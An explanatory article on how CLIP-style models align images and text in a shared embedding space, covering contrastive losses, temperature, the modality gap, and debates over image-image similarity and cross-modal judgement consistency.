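# Agreement between text and images in shared embedding spaces, and how it fails under distribution shift

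## What does it mean for text and images to agree in a shared embedding space?

In a shared embedding space, a model represents both images and text as vectors (lists of numbers), so that one calculation can compare a picture with a sentence. Engineers use these spaces to search photographs by phrase, to sort images into categories without labelled examples, and as parts of larger systems. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, to make each image more similar to its own text than to the texts of other images.

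An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called the input's embedding. CLIP has one encoder for each modality, or form of content, here text and images. The image encoder takes pixels, and the text encoder takes at most 76 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because the two networks differ in design, each ends in a linear projection, a multiplication by a learned matrix, so that their output vectors have the same number of entries.

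CLIP compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In two dimensions, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 because they point the same way, although one is twice as long. Vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0, and opposite vectors have a similarity of −1. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine similarity equals the dot product.

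### One image and three descriptions

Zero-shot classification means labelling an image by choosing the class description whose embedding is most similar to the image's. It requires a written description of each class but no labelled examples. The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* gives an example in which the image is a diagram and the three texts are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The image encoder produces one vector, the text encoder produces three, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector. It multiplies each similarity by 100 and applies a softmax, which raises e to each score and divides each value by their sum, so that the results add up to one. The output is 99.3% for the diagram, 0.4% for the dog and 0.3% for the cat.

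These probabilities imply that the similarity for "a diagram" is about 0.055 higher than for "a dog" and about 0.058 higher than for "a cat". The probabilities determine only these differences, so the full calculation below assumes a similarity of 0.25 for "a diagram".

| Description | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a diagram" | 0.250 | 25.0 | 99.3% |
| "a dog" | 0.195 | 19.5 | 0.4% |
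| "a cat" | 0.192 | 19.2 | 0.3% |

Adding 0.4 to all three similarities would not change the probabilities, but the factor of 100 affects them greatly. This factor is the inverse of the temperature, the number by which CLIP divides similarities before the softmax. At a temperature of 1 instead of 0.01, the same similarities would give 34.6%, 32.8% and 32.6%. The 99.3% therefore reflects a lead of about 0.05 in similarity over two poor matches. One of the three descriptions would also rank highest for a photograph of a bicycle, even if none of them fit it.

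Choosing the description nearest to an image tests whether the two modalities agree. Each encoder receives only its own modality, so when a photograph of a dog lands closer to "a dog" than to "a cat", two separate computations have produced compatible results. Radford and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with human labels, and the nearest description matched the human label for 76.2% of the images. A match requires the image encoder, the text encoder and the human label to agree, so a miss alone does not show which of them is at fault. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. If both are described only as "crane", the text encoder gives them the same embedding, however good the image encoder is.

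### Pair similarity, structural agreement and judgement consistency

The number in the example is a pair similarity, which is the cosine similarity between one image and one text. This is the most common meaning of agreement in a shared space, but it describes only a single pair. Its absolute size is also hard to interpret, partly because image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this separation the modality gap.

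Structural agreement is the degree to which images have the same neighbours and mutual similarities as the texts that describe them. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measure it on a collection of image-caption pairs. For each pair, they find the k images nearest to its image and, separately, the k captions nearest to its caption, then count how many pairs appear on both lists. If k is 10 and three pairs appear on both, the score is 0.3. Structural agreement is the average score over the collection. The lists can differ even when both are sensible. In one of the paper's illustrations, the image nearest to a picture of a car shows another car at the same angle, while the nearest caption is about the same make of car, seen from any angle.

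This procedure never compares an image with a text directly, so it works even for two models that share no space. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that models trained separately on text and on images can surpass explicitly aligned vision-language models in structural agreement. If we applied the same large rotation to every image embedding in CLIP and left the text embeddings alone, each image would keep the same neighbours, so structural agreement would not change. The pair similarities would change, however, and zero-shot classification might well collapse.

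Judgement consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same answer when the same content arrives as text or as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the fraction of questions on which a model gives the same answer to a typed version, a version drawn as an image, and a mixture of the two. The fraction doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every format counts as consistent. Matching content across formats is hard because a photograph contains depth, layout and incidental detail that no sentence fully matches. The paper avoids most of this difficulty by using pictures of written text, which makes the comparison clean but covers only a narrow sort of image.

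A model can give contradictory answers to the same question in text and in pictures even when the pictures match the text well. *ValueGround* (2026), which tests how models apply cultural values to pictures, includes an item set in Brazil that asks whether a woman earning more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. In the text-only version, Gemma, Google's family of open models, selects "Disagree". When a pair of pictures replaces the written options, Gemma selects the picture of tension and discomfort, which stands for the opposite view. The test's quality-control loop rejected pictures whose meaning did not fit the option, so an encoder could correctly match each picture with its option and the two answers would still conflict. This single item was chosen as an illustration, so it shows that such conflicts can happen but not how often.

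Conversely, systems can behave alike even when their internal representations are misaligned, as in 2025 work by Smith and co-authors and by Kumar and co-authors, both cited by Koepke and colleagues. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that two systems' representations share the same structure.

### Dual encoders and multimodal language models

CLIP is a dual encoder, which means it encodes images and text with separate networks and compares the resulting embeddings only at the end, with a dot product. It doesn't generate text, so it can only classify an image by comparing it with descriptions that someone supplies. It can classify a text the same way. For example, suppose we have a photograph of a man slipping a stranger's wallet into his coat and a sentence that describes the scene, and we compare each with the descriptions "a theft" and "a kindness". The classifications are consistent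 if the photograph and the sentence are both closer to the same description.

Even in this simple arrangement, an image and a text can have very similar embeddings and still be assigned to different descriptions. Call the image embedding x, the text embedding t, and the embeddings of the two descriptions a and b. The image is assigned to the first description when x · (a − b) is positive, and the text is assigned to it when t · (a − b) is positive. Consistency therefore depends only on the direction a − b, whereas the similarity of x and t depends on all directions. Suppose that in two dimensions a − b points along the first axis, with x = (0.1, 0.995) and t = (−0.1, 0.995). The cosine similarity of x and t is 0.98, but the image is assigned to the first description and the text to the second.

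The two judgements are guaranteed to coincide if the angle between x and t is smaller than the angle between x and the boundary that separates the descriptions. Here the first angle is about 11.5 degrees and the second about 5.7, so the guarantee does not apply. Close calls, which are often the interesting cases in moral or political matters, require extremely high similarity between x and t for the guarantee to hold.

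A multimodal language model works differently from a dual encoder. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual parts: a visual encoder, a projector (also called an adapter) that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take in, and the language model itself. Text enters the language model directly. The model then processes the image and text together through its layers and generates a reply token by token. The visual encoder may come from a dual encoder such as CLIP, but the text no longer passes through that dual encoder's text encoder. A high CLIP similarity score therefore describes CLIP, and we need separate evidence to draw conclusions from it about a language model that uses CLIP's image encoder.

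Which vectors to compare is also less clear in such a model, because it has a sequence of vectors at each layer instead of a single embedding for the image and another for the text. van Sprang and colleagues average over the tokens of each modality and report the layer with the best match. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, instead use the position where the model is about to produce its answer. Working with audio and images, they found that the information predicting whether two answers will differ lies mostly outside the small set of directions that carries the answer. Two reasonable measures of "agreement in the shared space" of one model could therefore capture quite different quantities.

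### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is now given. For multimodal language models, more than one dataset can serve as the reference. Oh and colleagues use the instruction-tuning data, which are questions and replies about images from a late stage of training. For CLIP, the natural reference is the image-caption pairs it was trained on, and a photograph that is unusual relative to one of these datasets can be ordinary relative to the other.

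The images may change while the texts stay mostly the same. For example, a model trained on web photographs may receive sketches, blurred frames or satellite images.

The wording may change while the images stay the same. Oh and colleagues produce this shift by translating English questions into languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Greek, but much smaller changes also count. Radford and colleagues noticed that the texts in CLIP's training data were usually full sentences and rarely single words, so a class name alone was unusual. Writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of just the label raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points.

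A concept may be missing from the training pairs. CLIP's training data came from 500,000 search queries, based on words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, with up to 20,000 pairs per query. This coverage is broad but sparser for specialised subjects. Zero-shot CLIP was weak at detecting tumours in lymph node tissue, classifying satellite images and recognising German traffic signs. It is unclear whether missing concepts explain these failures, because the images also look unlike most web photographs, and the kinds of shift overlap in practice.

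Finally, the relation between images and captions may change even when each image and each sentence is familiar on its own. The distributions of images and texts stay fixed while their joint distribution changes. For example, a model trained on captions that mostly describe what is visible learns that a text restates its image, but the caption "lovely start to the holidays" under a photograph of a flooded kitchen does not describe the scene. Oh and colleagues allow for this change within what they call joint shift, in which both inputs change and the relation between them may change as well. On moral judgement, *MM-SCALE* (2026) points out that an act that seems risky in writing can become acceptable once the image shows an emergency, so the image alters the meaning of the text instead of repeating it.

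### What an audit by agreement would claim

Suppose a developer has thoroughly tested a system's judgements in text and wants to know whether it judges pictures of the same situations in the same way. An audit by agreement would measure how closely the system's image embeddings match its embeddings of the corresponding texts and, where the match is good, conclude that the text results also hold for the images. This conclusion depends on two separate claims, first that the system represents a picture and its description similarly, and second that similar representations lead to similar judgements, including on material outside the audit's sample.

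According to *MAVEN* (2026), many tests of the values that models express remain largely text-only. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that the same is true of moral benchmarks. Yet *MM-SCALE* notes that vision-language models already make socially relevant judgements in content moderation, assistive advice and embodied settings such as robots.

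Direct evidence also shows that text results can mislead. Yang and colleagues gave models the same dilemmas in writing and as rendered scenes, and varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. In text, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B, a model from Meta, would act rose from 0.1 when ten would die to save one to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. A reviewer who read only the text results would have missed that the model was largely insensitive to these consequences when the dilemmas were shown as images.

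Testing the images directly is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues built a generator and more than 84,000 controlled samples. One picture in *ValueGround* went through three versions, because the first did not fit its meaning and the second contained readable text that gave the answer away. Comparing embeddings takes far less work, since it requires only a set of matched images and texts and one pass through the encoders, without anyone judging the items. But it is useful only if agreement tracks judgement on pairs that nobody has put to the system as questions, some of which will differ from the training data in the ways just described.

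## How does training on image-caption pairs bring the two modalities together?

Radford and colleagues trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch, so at first the image encoder's vector for a photograph of a dog had no meaningful relation to the text encoder's vector for "a dog". All later agreement came from training on image-caption pairs, which adjusted the weights of both networks to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error.

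Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each image's caption. This was inefficient because people can caption the same photograph in many ways. A language model with 63 million parameters learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained and ignored their order. They then gave the simpler model the easier task of picking an image's caption from a set of candidates. This made learning another four times as efficient, and CLIP uses this task.

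### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of N image-caption pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768. The image encoder turns the images into N vectors, the text encoder turns the captions into N more, and the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. At CLIP's batch size this gives a table of about a billion similarities, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to real pairs. With three pairs, the table might look like this:

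| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | **0.30** | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Image 2 | 0.32 | **0.45** | 0.12 |
| Image 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | **0.33** |

The program divides each similarity in a row by the temperature and applies a softmax, which gives each text a probability of being that image's caption. The loss for the row is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right caption. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The average over all rows is

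L(image → text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and text j, and τ is the temperature. The numerator contains only the matched pair, while the denominator sums over all N texts in the row, including the match. This loss is usually called InfoNCE, the name used in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), although Radford and colleagues trace the construction to Sohn (2016).

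CLIP also applies the softmax down each column, to match each text to its image, and averages the row and column losses. In the table, text 1 is more similar to image 2 (0.32) than to image 1 (0.30), and at a temperature of 0.07, image 1 gets a probability of only 0.42 in the first column. Training on rows alone would do little to correct this, because every image is already most similar to its own text.

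The program then calculates how each weight in the two encoders affects the loss and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. The 400 million pairs make about 12,200 batches, and Radford and colleagues trained on all of them 32 times.

### Margins and temperature

In the first row of the table, the match has a similarity of 0.30 and the other texts have similarities of 0.20 and 0.15. At a temperature of 0.07, the initial value in CLIP's training, the exponentials are about 72.6, 17.4 and 8.5. The match therefore has a probability of 72.6/98.5, or about 0.74, and the loss is 0.31. At a temperature of 0.01, the same similarities give the match a probability of about 0.99995 and a loss of about 0.00005.

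As in zero-shot classification, the loss depends only on the margins, the amounts by which the match's similarity exceeds those of the other texts. A row with 0.80 for the match and 0.79 for each of the others would do far worse, since at a temperature of 0.01 the match would get a probability of only 0.58. The loss therefore does not require a matched pair to reach a similarity near 1, and a similarity of 0.30 can give a loss near zero if the other similarities are low enough.

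The margin needed depends on the number of competing texts. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.10 is decisive against two texts. But if all 32,767 mismatched texts in a CLIP batch trailed the match by exactly 0.10, their combined exponentials would reduce its probability to 0.40. The match would need a lead of about 0.15 to reach 0.99.

The temperature also determines which pairs the model learns from. In *IsoCLIP*, Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) give the slope of the row loss with respect to the matched similarity as (p − 1)/τ, where p is the probability of the match. In our row, the size of this slope is about 3.8 at a temperature of 0.07 and 0.005 at 0.01, so at the lower temperature the row has almost no effect on the weights. Mismatched texts push the image away in proportion to their probabilities. The text with similarity 0.20 pushes about twice as hard as the one with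 similarity 0.15 at a temperature of 0.07, and about 150 times as hard at 0.01. Low temperatures therefore concentrate training on the captions that are easiest to confuse with the right one.

CLIP learns its temperature along with its weights. Radford and colleagues kept the temperature from falling below 0.01 because training became unstable otherwise. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) report in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that it converges to 0.01.

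### What similarity would mean after perfect training

We can work out what the similarities would be if training reached the lowest possible loss. Suppose someone draws an image x from the training data, one text from the captions that go with x, and N − 1 texts at random from all captions, and then shuffles the texts. If text i is the real caption, the probability of drawing this list is p(tᵢ | x) times p(tⱼ) for every other text. Dividing by the product of p(t) over all N texts leaves p(tᵢ | x)/p(tᵢ), so Bayes' theorem gives

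P(text i is the caption) = [ p(tᵢ | x)/p(tᵢ) ] / Σⱼ [ p(tⱼ | x)/p(tⱼ) ]

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these true ones. Comparing this fraction with the one in the InfoNCE formula shows that exp(s/τ) must be proportional to p(t | x)/p(t). The factor may differ between images because it cancels within each row. *OODBench* (2026) notes that this factor doesn't change how the model ranks texts for a given image.

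The same reasoning for the columns shows that exp(s/τ) must be proportional to p(x | t)/p(x), with a factor that may differ from text to text. Both ratios equal p(x, t)/(p(x) p(t)), so both conditions can hold only if the factor is the same for all images and texts. Taking logarithms gives

s(x, t)/τ = log [ p(x, t) / (p(x) p(t)) ] + C

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if captions were assigned to images at random. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state this result for CLIP's two-way loss in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

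For example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 training captions is "a dog", but 1 in 20 people would caption a particular photograph that way. The ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9, so at a temperature of 0.01 the ideal similarity is 0.039 above the level for an unrelated text. Suppose also that 1 in 10 million captions is "a Norwegian lundehund", a rare breed, but 1 in 1,000 people would write it for this photograph. The ratio is then 10,000, and the ideal similarity is 0.092 above that level. The breed name gets the higher similarity, although fifty times fewer people would write it. The ideal similarity measures how specifically a text and an image go together, and only weakly indicates how likely people are to use the text.

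All of these probabilities describe the training pairs. Where people caption images differently, the ratio changes but the model's similarities stay the same, so they can be misleading even if the model was trained perfectly.

The result also assumes unlimited data, a search that finds the lowest loss, and encoders that can produce whatever similarities the formula requires. Uesaka and colleagues doubt that the last two hold in practice. Cosine similarity limits what the encoders can produce. With 512 numbers per embedding, the table of similarities between all images and all texts has a rank of at most 512, and the true log ratios may not fit into such a table. However, Uesaka and colleagues show that if the scores s/τ are everywhere within Δ of the ideal, the loss of a classifier built from class descriptions changes by at most 2Δ.

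There is some evidence that similarities from real models carry information about these ratios. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) used an existing CLIP model to weight each training image by exp(a · s), where s is the image's similarity to a prompt such as "A photo of pets". If the formula holds, these weights make the training data resemble a collection of pet photographs. After four to six passes through the data, a new CLIP model trained with the weights was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate at classifying pets than one trained without them. The team had to lower a from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow, so the experiment supports the ordering of the scores more than their exact size.

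The log ratio may also not be what makes the embeddings useful. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that good representations need not capture pointwise mutual information, partly because some methods with no obvious relation to it outperform InfoNCE. That argument concerns models trained on altered copies of the same input. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) corrected InfoNCE so that it estimates the ratios consistently, and found that the better estimates did not improve self-supervised learning. The formula is best read as describing what a similarity score approximates; why the embeddings are useful is a separate, empirical question.

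### The sigmoid loss

SigLIP, a model that Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, a function that turns a single number into a probability. The model treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether this image and this text belong together:

P(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s/τ + b)))

The term b is a learned bias. The loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct answers, which are "yes" on the diagonal and "no" everywhere else.

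With a temperature of 0.01 and a bias of −25, the similarities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 from our example give match probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. If all three similarities rose by 0.10, the probabilities of the two wrong texts would rise to 0.993 and 0.5. The softmax loss would not change, but the sigmoid loss would increase sharply unless the bias fell to −35. The bias sets the similarity at which the match probability is 0.5, so we can compute a match probability for a single pair without a list of alternatives.

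Perfect training leads to the same log ratio as before. In each row, one pair is a match and N − 1 are not, so the true odds of a match are the ratio p(x, t)/(p(x) p(t)) divided by N − 1, and s/τ + b equals the log ratio minus log(N − 1). Uchiyama and colleagues interpret CLIP and SigLIP scores in the same way. The two losses are different, but under both, a high similarity approximates a high log ratio.

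Some models, such as SLIP (2022) and SigLIP 2 (2025), add a loss that compares images with each other. SLIP trains its image encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image.

### What the loss leaves free

We can split the loss for one row into two terms:

−log p = −sᵢᵢ/τ + log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

The first term falls as the matched image and text move together, and the second falls as the image moves away from the texts in the batch. In 2020 Wang and Isola proposed measures for the two resulting properties, alignment and uniformity. Mager and colleagues describe alignment as the average distance between the embeddings of matched pairs, and uniformity as a measure of how evenly embeddings spread over the unit sphere. Uniformity matters because an encoder that gave every input the same vector would have perfect alignment but be useless.

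Wang and Isola studied a single encoder applied to two versions of each input. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove a corresponding result for two modalities in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. If the encoders can place embeddings anywhere on the sphere, then as the number of pairs grows, the loss reaches its minimum only when every image coincides with its text and both modalities spread out uniformly. This treats each image as having exactly one text of its own, but a real caption can fit many images. As Uesaka and colleagues point out, "a photo of dogs" could go with any number of images, and one text vector can't coincide with all of them unless those images share a single vector too. In practice, image and text embeddings also stay in separate regions, for reasons that remain in dispute.

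Every dot product in the loss is between an image embedding and a text embedding, so the loss constrains the similarity between two images or two texts only indirectly. For example, suppose two captions each have a similarity of 0.30 with the same image, which puts each of them about 72.5 degrees from it. Their embeddings could be identical, or they could lie on opposite sides of the image with a similarity of −0.82 to each other.

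Goel, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *CYCLIP*, illustrate how this freedom can produce contradictory classifications. In their example, the embedding of a cat photograph is closer to the caption about a cat than to the caption about a dog, but also closer to a picture of a dog than to another picture of a cat. Classifying the photograph by its nearest caption therefore gives "cat", while classifying it by its nearest labelled image gives "dog".

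Goel and colleagues measured how often a test image got the same label from the nearest caption as from the nearest labelled training image. They used their own CLIP model, trained on only 3 million image-caption pairs. The two labels agreed for 44.6% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, for 16.2% in its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, and for 16.3% in ImageNet.

CyCLIP adds two penalties to the usual loss. For any two image-caption pairs, the first penalty is the squared difference between the similarity of the two images and the similarity of their two captions. This penalty trains directly for a form of structural agreement. The second is the squared difference between the similarity of the first image to the second caption and the similarity of the second image to the first caption. With both penalties, the agreement between labels rose to 48.8%, 20.4% and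 19.2%, and zero-shot accuracy rose by 10% to 24% relative to the ordinary loss.

The low agreement comes from the weakness of Goel and colleagues' CLIP model as well as the geometry they describe. On CIFAR-100, the right class was among the model's top three captions for only 34.7% of images, and two inaccurate classifiers will often disagree because they make different mistakes. The improvement with CyCLIP suggests that the extra constraints help at this scale, but most of the disagreement remained. The experiment doesn't show how often the same disagreement would occur in a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

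### Are similarities between images unreliable?

People routinely use CLIP to compare images with each other, for example to search a collection for pictures like a given one. Researchers disagree about whether the missing constraint makes these comparisons unreliable.

In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue that CLIP's embeddings are poorly suited to comparing images with each other because CLIP is trained only to match images with text. They call this problem intra-modal misalignment. In their main test, they convert an image-to-image search into a text-to-image search. They take the prompt "a photo of" followed by an invented word, and adjust the vector for that word over 150 steps until the prompt's embedding is close to the query image's. They then search with the text embedding instead of the image embedding. The text embedding can't contain more information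 about the image than the image embedding it imitates, so any improvement should come from comparing across modalities, as CLIP does in training.

The conversion improved the image searches. Across 15 datasets, mean average precision (100 when every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one) rose from 39.2 to 41.2 for a small CLIP model, from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one and from 55.5 to 58.3 for SigLIP. The conversion made almost no difference for SLIP, which has an image-image loss (35.1 against 35.3). A similar procedure that turned captions into image-like vectors improved searches for texts. But the conversion does not improve embeddings in general. When Mistretta and colleagues applied it to zero-shot classification, which already compares images with texts, the small CLIP model's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.4%.

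Magistri and colleagues, whose team includes two members of the earlier one, support this view with a calculation. They find that when training adjusts an image's features to increase its similarity to a caption, the change depends only on the caption and the image itself. The image matters only because the model scales its vector to length one. They conclude that the loss does not promote alignment among images. The calculation is right about direct effects, but images can still affect one another indirectly. If two photographs have similar captions, training pulls both towards the same region, and because the encoder uses the same weights for both, an update for one can also change the other's features.

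Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, use this indirect link as a counterargument. Suppose that in two dimensions the text "cat" has the vector (1, 0), and two images with vectors of length one each have a similarity of 0.8 with it. Each image must be at (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6), so their similarity to each other is either 1 or 0.28. Knowing how similar each image is to "snow", at (0, 1), tells us which position it has. In a space with d dimensions, an image's similarities to d texts that point in sufficiently different directions determine its vector, so the similarities between images follow from those between images and texts. Herzog and Wang also show how to recover the similarities between images without knowing the text vectors, using the table of image-text similarities and the fact that every image vector has length one. For 512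 dimensions this means solving for 131,328 unknowns, which is feasible because each image provides one equation and there are millions of images.

This answers the claim that image similarities are arbitrary, but only if the texts cover every direction in the space. Yi and colleagues found that in CLIP's embeddings of a standard set of captioned photographs, images and texts each collapse into fewer dimensions, which overlap only partly. If part of an image's vector is at right angles to every text vector, the image's similarities to texts can't determine which way that part points. Even when the similarities between images are fully determined, they may not be good measures of what a user wants to compare.

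Herzog and Wang ran the same tests on models that learned from images alone. If the missing image-image loss caused CLIP's problems, these models should not have them. On an easy set of cat and dog photographs, CLIP scored 99.3 when searching with text but only 87.1 when searching with an image, which had looked like a sign of misalignment. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two leading image-only models, scored even lower in the image search, at 81.8 and 84.3. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 also had nearly identical overlaps between same-class and different-class similarities, although only SigLIP 2 has an image-image objective.

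Herzog and Wang instead attribute the low scores to ambiguity in the task. A photograph of a cat on a sofa may reasonably be closer to a dog on the same sofa than to a cat in a garden, and a single query image does not show that only the animal matters. To test this, they compared images using only the directions along which the embeddings of ImageNet class names vary most. The averages below are for image search over 13 datasets.

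| Model | Image-image loss | Original embeddings | Invented word | Class-name directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | No | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP, large | No | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | Yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 58.6 | not given | 64.4 |

Restricting the directions helped more than the invented word for every model with results for both methods. It helped SigLIP 2 as much as SigLIP, so most of the available improvement has little to do with whether a model was trained with an image-image loss. But the restriction made results worse when the labels concerned something other than the main object. On driving scenes, precision fell by 2.3 points for weather and 1.0 for time of day. We would expect this if the discarded directions held information that was irrelevant to the other tasks.

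The invented word had no effect on SLIP, which still fits Mistretta and colleagues' explanation. But SLIP is a much weaker model than SigLIP, scoring 4.9 on a dataset of cars where SigLIP scores 65.7, so the two differ in more than their loss. Magistri and colleagues improved image search by removing directions in which CLIP's mapping between text and images is uneven. Herzog and Wang's method is similar, and the two teams disagree mainly about whether the removed content is a training error or detail that the task doesn't need. The weather result supports the view that it is unneeded detail, at least for the directions that Herzog and Wang removed.

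Image-only models do better on some tasks. On a dataset of Oxford landmarks, where the right answers are much less ambiguous, DINOv3 scored 91.4 and no CLIP or SigLIP model in the comparison exceeded 64.5. SigLIP 2, which adds an image-image objective, scored 52.5 with its original embeddings, so that objective did not eliminate the difference. DINOv3 is also larger than most of the other models and learned from different data, so the difference is hard to attribute to any one cause. Herzog and Wang say their experiments show that the earlier evidence does not establish misalignment, but do not rule it out.

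Similarities between CLIP's image embeddings seem to be informative but to mix many features, including objects, backgrounds and lighting. This affects any measure of structural agreement, since lists of nearest images depend on these similarities. For instance, someone comparing how a model represents moral situations would first have to decide which features of the pictures should count.

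## Why do image and text embeddings stay apart, and does it matter?

Trained models keep images and texts apart even though the contrastive loss would be lowest if every image coincided with its own caption. Liang and colleagues found this modality gap in models of photographs, videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. They measure it as the distance between the mean image embedding x̄ and the mean text embedding t̄, and most later work does the same:

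gap = ‖x̄ − t̄‖

For CLIP and 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, the gap was 0.82. The largest possible value is 2.

Squaring the distance shows what goes into it:

‖x̄ − t̄‖² = ‖x̄‖² + ‖t̄‖² − 2 x̄ · t̄

Because every embedding has length one, ‖x̄‖² is the average cosine similarity between two images from the collection, ‖t̄‖² is the average between two texts, and x̄ · t̄ is the average between an image and a text paired at random. Liang and colleagues report averages of 0.47 for images and 0.51 for captions, so a gap of 0.82 implies an average of about 0.15 for random image-text pairs.

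Matched pairs score only slightly higher. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Compromise*, measured an average of 0.27 for matched pairs in a released CLIP model. Two unrelated photographs are therefore usually more similar than a photograph and its own caption. If we searched a mixed collection of photographs and captions with a photograph as the query, the top results would mostly be photographs, even if one caption described the query perfectly.

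### When an offset leaves rankings unchanged

Zero-shot classification works despite the gap because it compares an image only with texts. Suppose we move an image embedding x by an offset c. Its dot product with a candidate text tⱼ becomes

(x + c) · tⱼ = x · tⱼ + c · tⱼ

If c · tⱼ is the same for every candidate, adding c to x changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Scaling x + c back to length one divides every score by the same number, which doesn't affect the ranking either.

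Now suppose we move the texts by c instead. The dot product x · (tⱼ + c) equals x · tⱼ + x · c, so every score changes by the same amount, whatever c is. But scaling the texts back to length one divides each score by the length of tⱼ + c, whose square is 1 + 2c · tⱼ + ‖c‖². These lengths are equal only if c · tⱼ is the same for every candidate, which is the same condition as before. It means that c must be at right angles to the difference between any two candidates. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for nearest-neighbour search.

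The gaps in real models meet the condition only roughly, and candidates' scores are close enough that a small deviation can change their ranking. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with "a theft" and 0.28 with "a loan", and the offset has dot products of 0.01 and 0.05 with the two texts. Moving the image by the offset changes the scores to 0.31 and 0.33, so "a loan" now ranks first. If the two texts have a similarity of 0.8 with each other and the offset has length 0.82, the angle between the offset and the line joining the texts is about 86 degrees instead of 90.

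The same arithmetic applies to judgement consistency, which depends on the signs of x · (a − b) and t · (a − b) for an image x, a text t and two descriptions a and b. If the gap vector x̄ − t̄ has a dot product of −0.04 with a − b, images score 0.04 lower on this contrast than texts do, on average. A sentence with a score of 0.02 might then describe a photograph with a score of −0.02, and the two would get different labels because of an offset that isn't specific to that photograph.

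Liang and colleagues observed an effect of this kind. They had CLIP label each of 10,954 photographs of faces with one of 21 descriptions, including "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". When they widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 with a shift computed from COCO, the share of faces given a crime-related label fell from 15.5% to 13.2% for White faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces. Overall accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, so measuring accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the change.

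### Narrow cones at the start of training

Liang and colleagues argue that the gap between image and text embeddings exists before training begins. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In a randomly initialised ResNet, a common type of image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. The cone also appeared when the inputs were random noise, so the data cannot be the cause. The cone mostly disappeared when they removed the non-linear steps between the layers of a simple network. Twenty-five random initialisations of the same network produced 25 distinct cones for the same data, so CLIP's two encoders should start out with different cones.

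To explain why training does not bring the image and text cones together, "Mind the Gap" moved CLIP's trained image and text embeddings towards each other by varying amounts and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. The result at 0.01 is weak evidence on its own, because training had already adjusted the embeddings to have a low loss where they were, so most changes would raise it. The role of temperature is better supported, because fine-tuning CLIP at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1 produced a smaller gap at each higher temperature.

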